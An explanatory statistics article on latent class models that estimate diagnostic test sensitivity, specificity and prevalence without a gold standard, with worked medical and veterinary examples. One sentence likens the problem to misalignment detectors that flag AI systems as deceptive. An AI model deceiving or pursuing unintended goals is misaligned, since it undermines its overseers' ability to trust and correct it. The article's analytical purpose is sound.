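# Latent class models for estimating the accuracy of imperfect tests without a gold standard

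## Measuring a test's errors when the truth is unknown

A latent class model is a statistical model that uses the pattern of agreement between several imperfect tests to estimate how often the tests err and how common a condition is, when nobody knows the true state of any case. Each patient belongs to one of two classes, infected or not infected, and the class is called "latent" because it is not observed. Epidemiologists and veterinary scientists have used such models since 1980, mostly for infections that no available test detects reliably.

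### The basic measures

A test with two outcomes can miss a condition that is present or report one that is absent. Counting these errors directly requires a gold standard, a reference that shows the true state of each case without error. The table below assumes one exists and uses numbers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) document *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

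| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test positive | 44 | 1 | 45 |
| Test negative | 7 | 168 | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that a test is positive when the condition is present, estimated here as 44/51, or 86.3%. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that a test is negative when the condition is absent, here 168/169, or 99.4%. Prevalence is the share of a population that has the condition, here 51/220, or 23.2%.

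A patient who gets a result usually wants to know how likely it is to be correct. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct (44/45, or 97.8%), and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct (168/175, or 96.0%). Both depend heavily on prevalence. If the same test were used in a population where only 1% have the condition, its positive predictive value would drop to about 60%.

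Youden's J, which William Youden proposed in 1950, combines sensitivity and specificity into one number, J = Se + Sp − 1. In the table, J is about 0.86. A perfect test has a J of 1. A test that calls everybody positive has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so its J is 0. A coin flip also has a J of 0.

With only 51 diseased subjects, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 74.3% to 93.2%. A larger study would narrow the interval but would not reduce errors in the reference, which are the subject here.

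### Why the gold standard is often missing

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) point out in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* that money, ethics and technical limits all make a perfect reference hard to obtain. The more accurate test is often more invasive. Doctors can confirm cancer from a tissue sample, but they take one only when they already strongly suspect cancer, so the people with confirmed diagnoses don't represent everyone who might be tested. Some conditions can be confirmed only by autopsy, which can also be wrong.

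Tuberculosis outside the lungs has no good reference test. It made up about 16% of the world's tuberculosis in 2019, some 1.6 million cases, according to *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable* (MacLean, Kohli and colleagues, 2022). Clinicians need fluid from around the brain or lungs, or material from a lymph node, and these samples often contain few bacteria. Culture, microscopy and DNA tests can all fail on the same sample for that reason.

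Culture, the official reference test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection common in northeast Thailand, almost never gives a false positive, but it misses many infections. In *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013) reanalysed 320 suspected cases from one Thai hospital and estimated that culture detected only about 62% of true infections. Culture was positive in 37% of these patients, whereas the reanalysis estimated that about 60% were infected. Researchers had scored an antibody test, ELISA, against culture, found a specificity of 73%, and discarded it. The reanalysis estimated its specificity at about 95%. These corrected figures come from latent class models that fixed culture's specificity at 100%, so they illustrate the problem but are weaker evidence that the method works.

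### What an imperfect reference does to the score

Simple arithmetic shows how a good test can look bad. Lim and colleagues imagine 200 subjects, 100 of them diseased. The reference test has a sensitivity of 80%, and the new test has a sensitivity of 95%. Both have a specificity of 100%, so the new test is better.

The reference is positive for 80 of the diseased subjects. The new test detects 76 of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 95%, which matches its true sensitivity. The 120 subjects who are negative on the reference include 100 healthy people and the 20 diseased people whom the reference missed. The new test correctly flags 19 of those 20, but all 19 are counted as false positives. Its apparent specificity is therefore 101/120, or 84%, although its true specificity is 100%.

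Subtil and colleagues derive the general formula. If the two tests err independently, the apparent specificity falls short of the true one by

prevalence × (1 − Se of the reference) × J of the new test ÷ share of subjects the reference calls negative.

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.16, which is the gap between 100% and 84%. A matching formula for sensitivity uses the reference's false positives in place of its misses. The gap grows with J, so the specificity of a better new test is underestimated by more. It also depends on prevalence. The same two tests would give an apparent specificity of 98% at a prevalence of 10%, and 58% at 80%. Two hospitals with different prevalence could therefore publish very different numbers for the same product without either making a mistake.

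An imperfect reference can also make a new test look better than it is. Suppose the new test had a sensitivity of 80% and missed exactly the same 20 patients as the reference. Its measured sensitivity and specificity would both be 100%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* likewise notes that the direction of misclassification bias depends on whether the two tests tend to err on the same patients. Because two tests can agree well and both be poor, the FDA asks manufacturers who lack a proper reference to report "percent agreement" and to avoid the words sensitivity and specificity.

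### Two older remedies

If one imperfect reference test is not enough, researchers can combine several into a composite reference standard, which uses a fixed rule to classify each subject as diseased or not. An "or" rule counts a subject as diseased if any of the tests is positive, while an "and" rule requires all of them to be positive.

The choice of rule matters a great deal. MacLean and colleagues looked at about 300 lymph node samples from a New Delhi hospital, each of which had gone through four tests for tuberculosis. They estimated that a composite requiring one positive result had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 83.9%. Requiring all four gave a perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 26.4%. (These estimates also come from a latent class model, since there was nothing else to check the composites against.)

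Adding more tests to a composite reference does not reliably improve it. If a composite counts a patient as positive when any of five independent tests is positive, and each test has a specificity of 95%, the composite's specificity is only 77%, because each test adds its own false positives. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, found that such a composite is sure to improve on a single reference only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite shares no errors with the new test. Neither condition holds for chlamydia, the infection they studied.

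The other remedy is discrepant analysis. The investigator runs the new test and an imperfect reference on everyone, then uses a third test, the resolver, only where the first two disagree. Where they agree, the investigator assumes they are right. This reduces the number of resolver tests needed, but it means the new test's results help determine what counts as the truth when its accuracy is measured.

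The FDA illustrates the consequences with the 220 subjects from the table above. An imperfect reference agrees with the new test on 211 of them. The resolver, a true gold standard in this example, retests the other nine and agrees with the new test on eight. The revised table implies a sensitivity of 45/46, or 97.8%, and a specificity of 174/174. The true figures were 86.3% and 99.4%. The error arose because both tests had missed the same six diseased people, and nobody retested them. Retesting only the disagreements can create agreement but never remove it, so even a coin flip as resolver would raise the apparent agreement.

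Published studies show the same increase. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, discrepant analysis raised the specificity of a laboratory's own DNA test from 88.6% to 93.6%, and its positive predictive value from 71.0% to 84.3%. Part of that increase may come from rightly correcting the reference's mistakes, but the design gives no way to tell how much.

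The remedies can be set side by side using a case that Subtil and colleagues chose to resemble real infections. The new test has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Two imperfect references each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, prevalence is 10%, and all errors are independent. Their formulas then give these scores for the new test:

| Method | Apparent Se | Apparent Sp |
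| --- | --- | --- |
| One imperfect reference | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Composite, "or" rule | 49.1% | 88.5% |
| Composite, "and" rule | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| Discrepant analysis | 93.8% | 89.5% |
| Truth | 90% | 90% |

The sensitivity estimate in the first row is so low because the condition is rare. Among 1,000 people, the single reference flags 60 who are ill and 45 who are not, so nearly half of those it flags are healthy. When the new test correctly gives these healthy people a negative result, it is counted as a miss. The "or" rule makes this problem worse. The "and" rule mostly fixes it but somewhat lowers the new test's estimated specificity.

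Discrepant analysis comes closest to the truth in this case, as Subtil and colleagues acknowledge, even though statisticians have criticised it harshly. Roughly, errors in the reference tests lower the new test's score, while using the new test to help define the truth raises it, and here the two effects nearly cancel. An investigator cannot rely on this without already knowing the error rates. Discrepant analysis also tends to overestimate a test's accuracy, which in medicine is usually worse than underestimating it.

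### The latent class idea

*Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) attributes the problems with composites to a simplistic classification whose uncertainty the analyst then ignores. For example, 21 of the lymph node samples were positive on examination of the cells or tissue but negative on all three tests for the bacterium itself. An "or" composite classifies all 21 patients as having tuberculosis, and every stricter composite classifies them all as free of it. The latent class model that MacLean and colleagues fitted gave each patient an 18% probability of tuberculosis, with an uncertainty interval from 4% to 73%. This estimate is vague, but it represents the uncertainty in four conflicting results more faithfully than a yes-or-no classification does.

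The idea came from Paul Lazarsfeld, a sociologist at Columbia University, who wanted to explain why answers to different items on a questionnaire are associated. He proposed that respondents fall into a few unobserved groups, and that group membership explains the association.

In an example from his 1968 book with Neil Henry, 500 of 1,000 people read journal A. Among those readers, 52% also read journal B, compared with 28% of everyone else, so the two habits are associated. The association disappears when the sample is split by education. Among the highly educated, 60% read B whether or not they read A, and among the less educated, 20% do. Education had produced the whole association by making people more likely to read both journals.

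This property is called conditional independence. For diagnostic tests, it means that among cases with the same true state, one test's result doesn't help predict another's. The worked example with 200 subjects relied on this property, since the new test caught 95% of the diseased people the reference had found and 95% of those it had missed.

Lazarsfeld reversed the reasoning. Even if nobody had recorded education, an analyst could ask what sizes of two hidden groups, and what reading habits within each, would produce the observed association. The same approach works for diagnostic tests, with infection in place of education and test results in place of journals. The hidden groups are then the infected and the uninfected, and the rates of positive and negative results within them give each test's sensitivity and specificity.

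Siu Hui and Stephen Walter applied this to diagnostic tests in 1980. Their design requires giving two tests together in two populations that differ in prevalence, and it assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations. Their data came from two tuberculosis skin tests, the Mantoux and the Tine, given to 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people at the Missouri State Sanatorium. When Lim and colleagues refitted the model to these data, they obtained prevalences of 2.8% and 71.6%, very close to the original results. The Tine test's specificity was estimated at 98.3%, compared with 95.1% when the Mantoux test served as the reference. Under the model, the difference arises because the Mantoux test misses some infected people, with an estimated sensitivity of 96.6%.

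Two skin tests that provoke the same reaction may not err independently. The FDA is wary of latent class models because different models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different accuracy estimates. Researchers still use them when they have few alternatives. *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis*, a recent example, applied latent class analysis to data from women in Cameroon, using three tests that each detect a different sign of the same parasite.

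Misalignment detectors are procedures that flag an AI system or one of its outputs as deceptive or as pursuing unintended goals. Their developers also have several imperfect tests and few labels they can trust.

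## How agreement between two tests reveals their accuracy

Two tests can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, worked out conditions under which the amount of agreement shows how accurate each test is. Their design, with both tests run in two or more populations, rests on three assumptions:

- prevalence differs between the populations;
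- each test has the same sensitivity and the same specificity in every population;
- the tests are conditionally independent.

Hui and Walter thought independence "should be reasonable if the tests have unrelated bases", and gave an X-ray and a blood test as an example. They also suggested that the populations could be subgroups of a larger one, such as men and women or different age groups. But a test's accuracy can differ between such subgroups, which would violate the assumption that it is constant across populations. Walter and Irwig (1988) point out in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that breast tissue changes with age, so a mammogram's error rates may change along with the prevalence of breast cancer.

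A difference in prevalence is easier to look for, since it should show up in the share of positive results. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis in African livestock, researchers had planned to analyze animals at abattoirs and live animals as two populations. The observed prevalence was similar in both, so they merged the groups and made up for the lost information with prior assumptions about accuracy and prevalence.

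### The four cells

Two tests sort the cases in a population into four cells. Write p for the prevalence, and number the tests 1 and 2. The expected share of cases in each cell is the sum of the two entries in its row:

| Test 1, test 2 | Cases with the condition | Cases without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +, + | p × Se₁ × Se₂ | (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) |
| +, − | p × Se₁ × (1 − Se₂) | (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × Sp₂ |
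| −, + | p × (1 − Se₁) × Se₂ | (1 − p) × Sp₁ × (1 − Sp₂) |
| −, − | p × (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂) | (1 − p) × Sp₁ × Sp₂ |

In the top row, a case with the condition gets two positives if both tests detect it, which has probability Se₁ × Se₂. A case without the condition gets two positives only if both results are false positives. Each test has a false positive rate of 1 − Sp, so this has probability (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂). In the two middle rows, one test is right and the other is wrong. In the bottom row, either both tests miss the condition or both are correctly negative.

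Conditional independence allows the two tests' probabilities to be multiplied. Constant accuracy means that only p changes from one population to the next.

### Solving an example

Suppose two populations of 2,000 cases each give these counts. The numbers are invented and contain no sampling error, so the calculation will give the exact answer.

| | +, + | +, − | −, + | −, − |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
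| Population A | 725 | 225 | 175 | 875 |
| Population B | 153 | 117 | 187 | 1,543 |

In population A, test 1 is positive for 47.5% of cases and test 2 for 45%. If the results were unrelated, both would be positive for 0.475 × 0.45, or about 21.4%. The actual figure is 36.25%. Under the model, this surplus of about 14.9 percentage points arises only because the population mixes two kinds of case, and a little algebra on the top row of the cell table shows that it equals

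p × (1 − p) × J₁ × J₂,

where J is Youden's J. More accurate tests produce a larger surplus, but so does a prevalence closer to one half. The surplus in one population therefore cannot show how good the tests are.

Plotting each population as a point (x, y, z) makes the solution easier to see. Here x is the share positive on test 1, y is the share positive on test 2, and z is the share positive on both. Population A is at (0.475, 0.45, 0.3625) and population B is at (0.135, 0.17, 0.0765).

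If everyone in a population is healthy, its x and y are the two false positive rates. Because the tests err independently, its z is x times y, so its point lies on the curved surface z = xy. A population in which everyone is diseased also lies on that surface, with the two sensitivities as its x and y. A mixed population is a weighted average of these two, so it lies on the straight line between them, and its prevalence is how far along that line it sits, as a fraction of the distance from the healthy point to the diseased one.

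Fienberg, Rinaldo and colleagues (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Latent Class Models For Contingency Table Data*, describe the same geometry in slightly different coordinates. They call the surface the "surface of independence" and a line through two of its points a secant line. For two tests and two classes, the secant lines fill the space of possible tables, so the model fits any table of counts. Infinitely many secant lines pass through a typical table.

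These solutions can differ widely, as they do in population A. If test 1 were perfectly accurate, prevalence would be 47.5%, and test 2 would have a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 83.3%. If test 2 were perfectly accurate, prevalence would be 45%, and test 1 would have a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 79.5%. Both solutions reproduce all four counts exactly.

Accuracy has to be the same in both populations, so population B rules out a perfect test 1 and a perfect test 2. If test 1 were perfect, the sensitivity of test 2 would be 76.3% in population A but 153/270, or 56.7%, in population B. If test 2 were perfect, the sensitivity of test 1 would be 80.6% in population A but 45% in population B. Equal accuracy also means that the points for both populations must lie on one line, and two distinct points determine that line. Prevalence must therefore differ between the populations,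 because the points would coincide if it were equal. If prevalence were nearly equal, a small sampling error in either point would greatly change the line's direction.

The line through B and A consists of the points B + t(A − B), or

x = 0.135 + 0.34t

y = 0.17 + 0.28t

z = 0.0765 + 0.286t.

Setting z equal to xy and simplifying gives t² − 2t − 0.5625 = 0. Its solutions are t = 1 ± 1.25, so the line meets the surface at t = −0.25 and t = 2.25.

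| Point | t | x | y | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone healthy | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Population B | 0 | 0.135 | 0.17 | 0.0765 |
| Population A | 1 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.3625 |
| Everyone diseased | 2.25 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Test 1 therefore has a false positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 90%. Test 2 has a false positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 80%. The healthy and diseased ends are 2.5 units of t apart. Population B lies 0.25 units from the healthy end, so its prevalence is 10%. Population A lies 1.25 units from that end, so its prevalence is 50%.

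We can also use these figures to divide each cell into diseased and healthy cases. Of the 225 cases in population A that are positive only on test 1, 180 have the condition. In population B, only 36 of 117 do. A case that is positive only on test 1 has an 80% chance of disease in population A and a 31% chance in population B, even though the tests work equally well in both.

With more than two populations, every population's point should fall on the same line, apart from sampling error. In *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, de Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues (2019) divided 1,473 cattle into 13 populations by administrative area and fitted the cell equations, with extra terms for errors that the two tests might share. They estimated that a commercial antibody test had a sensitivity of 85.4% and a specificity of 98.6%. The interval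 for sensitivity was wide, from 65.5% to 99.1%, because few animals were positive.

### The mirror solution

The quadratic yields two points on the surface, but nothing in the algebra labels one of them "healthy". Swapping the labels gives another complete solution:

| | Original solution | Mirror solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test 1: Se, Sp | 90%, 95% | 5%, 10% |
| Test 2: Se, Sp | 80%, 90% | 10%, 20% |
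| Prevalence in A | 50% | 50% |
| Prevalence in B | 10% | 90% |

In the mirror solution, both tests perform worse than chance, with a J of −0.85 for test 1 and −0.70 for test 2. It predicts the same count in every cell as the original solution, because swapping the labels only exchanges the two columns of the cell table. Collecting more data therefore would not help distinguish the two solutions.

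Hui and Walter choose between the two solutions using prior knowledge, such as that the established test has a positive J. Knowing this about one test is enough, because swapping the labels reverses the sign of J for both tests. This is a very mild assumption for a medical test already in use, but it would be a stronger one for a new test that nobody had checked against a known case.

### The tuberculosis data

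Hui and Walter's own example compared the Mantoux and Tine skin tests in a school district and a sanatorium. In the school district, 14 people were positive on both tests, 4 on the Mantoux only, 9 on the Tine only, and 528 on neither. The corresponding counts in the sanatorium were 887, 31, 37 and 367. Drawing the line through these two populations reproduces their published estimates, which they give with standard errors:

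| | Mantoux | Tine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 0.67% (± 0.38) | 1.59% (± 0.56) |
| Share of infections missed | 3.39% (± 0.69) | 3.12% (± 0.62) |

Hui and Walter checked the model's figures against 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture. The Mantoux test had missed 3.04% of them and the Tine test 3.31%, close to the model's figures. This is useful evidence because counting misses among confirmed cases doesn't require assuming independence. But these patients come from the same 1962 report as the sanatorium data, so the two groups may overlap, and the check covers only the sensitivities. The specificities still depend on independence, which is doubtful for two skin tests that both look for a hardened swelling on the arm.

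The model also added little in this example, because an older shortcut gives nearly the same error rates. The shortcut treats the Mantoux test as perfect and estimates the Tine test's false positive rate from the low-prevalence group alone (1.68%) and its miss rate from the high-prevalence group alone (3.38%). The Tine test's much worse specificity of 95.1%, also measured against the Mantoux test, comes from pooling the two groups. Hui and Walter acknowledge that the shortcut is adequate when prevalences are as extreme as these, about 3% and 72%. In the invented example, where the prevalences are 10% and 50%, it would put test 2's miss rate at 23.7% instead of 20%.

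The Tine test did far worse in a British trial from the same period. Lunn and Johnson (1978), in *Comparison of the tine and Mantoux tuberculin tests*, gave both tests to 307 people. About 59% of the Mantoux readings were positive, compared with 3.9% of the Tine readings, and another 15.5% of the Tine readings were doubtful. At least two thirds of the people with a positive Mantoux reading must therefore have had a negative Tine reading. Hui and Walter note that the cut-offs for a positive swelling affect the error rates, and this trial may have used different ones. It also tested different people, so the 3% miss rate should not be treated as a fixed property of the Tine test.

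### Three tests in one population

A third test can replace a second population. Suppose one hospital runs three tests on 4,000 patients. Test 3 is positive for 2,000 of them, and their results on tests 1 and 2 match the counts for population A. The other 2,000 are negative on test 3, and their results on tests 1 and 2 match the counts for population B.

If all three tests are conditionally independent, the result of test 3 is unrelated to the errors of the other two, so each of those tests is as accurate in patients positive on test 3 as in those negative on it. Prevalence differs between these two groups as long as test 3 is informative. The Hui–Walter assumptions therefore hold, and the same line gives the same answers, with 1,000 diseased patients among those positive on test 3 and 200 among those negative. Test 3 was positive in 1,000 of 1,200 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 83.3%,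 and negative in 1,800 of 2,800 healthy ones, a specificity of 64.3%, which is poor accuracy but enough to separate the groups.

The surplus agreement between each pair of tests leads to the same result. In this hospital it is 0.125 for tests 1 and 2, 0.085 for tests 1 and 3, and 0.070 for tests 2 and 3. Each surplus equals p × (1 − p) times the product of the two tests' J values. Dividing 0.085 by 0.070 cancels both the prevalence term and the J of test 3, leaving J₁/J₂, or about 1.21. We can therefore infer that test 1 is better than test 2 from its greater surplus agreement with test 3.

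To go from ratios to actual values one needs the prevalence. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived it from a quantity V that compares the association among all three tests with the associations between pairs. To compute V, subtract from each test's result (1 or 0) its average, multiply the three differences for each patient, and average the products over all patients. Then divide by the square root of the product of the three pairwise surpluses. Prevalence is

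p = ½ ± √(¼ − 1/(4 + V²)).

Their working paper prints a plus sign inside the root, which would put prevalence below 0 or above 1. In the hospital example, V is about 0.87, so prevalence is 30% or 70%, and 70% belongs to the mirror solution. With p = 0.3, the sensitivity of test 1 is its share of positive results plus (1 − p) × J₁, or 0.305 + 0.7 × 0.85, which is 90% as before.

Pepe and Janes wrote that they had no intuitive explanation yet for why prevalence depends on V alone. Substituting the model's probabilities into V suggests one. The accuracies cancel, leaving (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), the skewness of the hidden yes-or-no variable. This skewness is zero when half the patients are diseased and grows as the disease becomes rarer.

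Walter and Irwig applied the three-test model to real readings. Three experienced readers separately examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, and none saw it in 1,513. The model estimated a prevalence of 5.4% and the following error rates:

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
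| False positive rate | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Share of cases missed | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Share missed, judged by majority opinion | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |

Judging readers against the majority opinion makes every reader look better, partly because each reader's own vote counts toward the majority. But the model's estimates are much less certain. The standard errors on the miss rates are 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 men are estimated to have had the condition.

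Reader 2 appears to be the least accurate. Walter and Irwig caution that the same counts could arise if readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes. Three tests in one population give just enough information to calculate the unknowns, leaving none to check whether their errors are independent. In *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy*, Walter (2021) calls the minimum of three observations per person a "Rule of Three" and extends it to repeated use of the same test, where shared mistakes are an obvious worry.

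Three tests and several populations allow at least a partial check of the model. Bronsvoort, Toft and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, ran three antibody tests on cattle from five administrative divisions of Cameroon. With all three tests in the model, two had sensitivities of about 97%, while the third, a commercial kit called CHEKIT, detected only 33% of infections. The researchers then refitted the model to each pair of tests. In the full sample the estimates agreed within their uncertainty, but among young cattle the pairs that included CHEKIT gave noticeably different estimates. The researchers thought the small sample and CHEKIT's low sensitivity might explain the shift, but it could also mean that the hidden class had changed with the choice of tests.

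## When the data determine an answer, and how the model is fitted

Two tests in two populations give exactly enough information to calculate every unknown, as do three tests in one population. Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent proportions in the data shows which other designs might work.

### The counting rule

A set of R tests, each with two outcomes, can produce 2^R patterns of results. The shares of cases with each pattern add up to 1, so each population supplies 2^R − 1 free proportions, which statisticians call degrees of freedom. S populations supply S(2^R − 1). Under the Hui–Walter assumptions the unknowns are a sensitivity and a specificity for each test and a prevalence for each population, or 2R + S in all. There are enough proportions when

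S ≥ R ÷ (2^(R−1) − 1).

| Tests | Populations | Free proportions | Unknowns | Spare proportions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | any number S | S | S + 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 31 | 11 | 20 |

A single test always leaves two more unknowns than observed proportions, because each new population adds one of each. Designs with more proportions than unknowns allow a check of whether the model fits. Walter and Irwig warn that this check may miss violations of the model's assumptions, and that a poor fit does not show which assumption is wrong. They recommend three to five observers, which is enough to estimate every unknown without making the computation difficult.

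If each test's accuracy may differ between populations, each population must supply at least as many proportions as it has unknowns, so at least three tests are needed however many populations there are. Three is also the minimum when observers sort cases into more than two categories. Sequential testing makes the shortage of proportions worse if only people who are positive on one test go on to the next, because each new test then adds two unknowns but only one proportion.

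### Why counting is not enough

A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it to one value. The statistician Leo Goodman showed in 1974 that a model can be unidentifiable even when the proportions are at least as numerous as the unknowns. *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* (Jones, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) describes the contrary belief as common.

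For example, when two tests share errors, the model can allow for this with two extra terms, called covariances. One raises the share of diseased cases on which the tests agree, and the other does the same for healthy cases. With three populations, the model then has nine unknowns and the data supply nine observed proportions, so judging by the count, the data seem to determine every unknown.

Adding populations does not make the covariances identifiable. Each population is still a mixture of diseased and healthy cases, so all the populations' points lie on one line, as in the geometric picture above. Four numbers describe a line in three dimensions, and one more gives each population's position along it. The data from S populations therefore determine only 4 + S quantities, while the model has 6 + S unknowns. Each further population adds one to both totals, so the difference of two remains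 however many populations the researcher adds.

Under independence, the healthy and diseased ends of the line had to lie on a curved surface, and this fixed their positions. Covariances remove that requirement, so the ends can slide. In the invented example with populations A and B, moving the diseased end inwards from t = 2.25 to t = 1.75 gives another complete solution:

| | Independent errors | Some shared misses |
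| --- | --- | --- |
| Test 1: Se, Sp | 90%, 95% | 73%, 95% |
| Test 2: Se, Sp | 80%, 90% | 66%, 90% |
| Diseased cases positive on both tests | 72% | 57.7% |
| Prevalence in A | 50% | 62.5% |
| Prevalence in B | 10% | 12.5% |

Both solutions reproduce all eight counts exactly. A third population with a prevalence of 30% under the independent solution would have a prevalence of 37.5% under the other, and both would fit its counts equally well. A third population would help only if its prevalence were very high, and then only a little, because the diseased end of the line has to lie beyond every population on it.

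*Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* uses this design to study two coronavirus tests in three groups: people with symptoms, people with a known exposure, and everyone else. It correctly counts nine proportions for seven unknowns under independence. But its equations also contain the two covariances, and if both are free, the data alone cannot determine them.

Goodman's technique, which Jones and colleagues develop further, detects such failures. The analyst calculates how much each expected proportion changes when each unknown changes slightly. If some combination of small changes leaves every proportion the same, the model is not identifiable. Because the technique covers only small changes, it does not detect the mirror solution, which is usually far away.

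Extra tests help only if the analyst limits how the tests can depend on each other. Speybroeck, Praet and colleagues (2011), in *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence*, count the unknowns when tests in one population may depend on each other in any way. Three tests then give 7 proportions for estimating 15 unknowns, and four tests give 15 proportions for 31 unknowns.

### Equal prevalences and useless tests

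The Hui–Walter model can also break down when its assumptions about errors are correct, for instance when two populations have the same prevalence.

Erdfelder and Moshagen (2013), in *Conjoint measurement of disorder prevalence, test sensitivity, and test specificity*, point out that a proposal to split one large sample at random and treat the parts as separate populations cannot work. The parts have the same prevalence apart from sampling error, so two tests still supply only three distinct proportions. Software may still return an answer, but it comes from chance differences between the parts. Splitting by age or occupation can work if prevalence differs between the groups but the tests' accuracy is the same.

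Nearly equal prevalences cause trouble too. Take the two tests from the invented example, with 2,000 cases in each population. Suppose that in the population with higher prevalence, chance adds ten cases to each of the two cells where the tests agree and removes ten from each of the other two. The estimated sensitivity of test 1, whose true value is 90%, then depends heavily on how far apart the prevalences are:

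| True prevalences | Estimated sensitivity of test 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 10% and 50% | 91.6% |
| 30% and 40% | 95.1% |
| 30% and 32% | 118% |

The last figure is impossible, and fitting software would normally stop at 100%. Simulations in *Modeling Without a Gold Standard* (Louzada, Pereira and colleagues, 2014) showed the same pattern, with standard errors shrinking as the prevalences moved apart.

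A test with a J of zero causes a different failure. Suppose test 2 is positive equally often in diseased and healthy cases. Its results are then unrelated to those of test 1 in every population, so every population's point lies on the curved surface, as does the whole line through these points. Any two points on that line could be the healthy and diseased ends, so the accuracy of test 1 is not identifiable, even if test 1 is excellent. With three tests in one population, a useless third test likewise leaves only two informative tests, which are too few to identify their accuracy.

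### Fitting by the EM algorithm

When the data provide more independent proportions than there are unknown values to estimate, sampling error usually prevents any set of values from reproducing every count. The analyst then uses maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the values that make the observed counts most probable.

Calculating the error rates would be easy if we knew each patient's true state, as would calculating each patient's probability of disease if we knew the error rates and the prevalence. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between these two calculations. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, applied it to errors in patient records and called it "slow but sure". Researchers now also use their method to combine verdicts from AI judges.

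The chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers show how one round works. Walter and Irwig took their starting values from the majority verdict of the three readers: a prevalence of 4.5%, miss rates of 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%, and false positive rates of 1.4%, 3.7% and 1.3%. The expectation step uses these values to calculate the probability of disease for each pattern of readings, and multiplies it by the number of men with that pattern:

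| Readers 1, 2, 3 | Men | Probability of disease | Expected diseased men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −, −, − | 1,513 | 0.03% | 0.4 |
| −, −, + | 21 | 10.4% | 2.2 |
| −, +, − | 59 | 2.2% | 1.3 |
| −, +, + | 11 | 90.2% | 9.9 |
| +, −, − | 23 | 10.5% | 2.4 |
| +, −, + | 19 | 97.9% | 18.6 |
| +, +, − | 12 | 90.3% | 10.8 |
| +, +, + | 34 | 99.97% | 34.0 |

The maximisation step treats these fractional counts of men as if they had been observed. They add up to 79.7, so the new prevalence estimate is 79.7/1,692, or 4.7%. Reader 1 gave a negative reading to 13.8 of the 79.7, so that reader's new miss rate is 17.4%. The new miss rates for readers 2 and 3 are 29.7% and 18.8%. The next round starts from these values, and the steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

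The first round moves the estimate of reader 1's miss rate about a third of the way from 14.5% to the maximum likelihood estimate of 23.5%. Each round makes the observed counts at least as probable as before. But the algorithm can settle on the mirror solution if the starting values swap the diseased and healthy groups. And if every reader starts with a J of zero, every man gets the same probability of disease and the algorithm gets stuck.

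Dawid and Skene also give an example of how quickly a model can become too complex for its data. As Walter and Irwig describe it, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them did so three times. The model has 63 unknowns, and more than 5,000 combinations of ratings are possible, so most combinations never occur in a sample of ordinary size. Dawid and Skene tested the stability of their estimates by dropping observers or patients and refitting the model.

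### Bayesian fitting

Most current studies use Bayesian fitting, which combines the data with a prior distribution describing which values are considered plausible before the analysis. The prior for a sensitivity, specificity or prevalence is usually a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It carries roughly as much information as an earlier sample with *a* successes and *b* failures. Under Beta(1, 1), every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

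Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, fitted the model with a Gibbs sampler, which resembles EM but replaces expected numbers with random draws:

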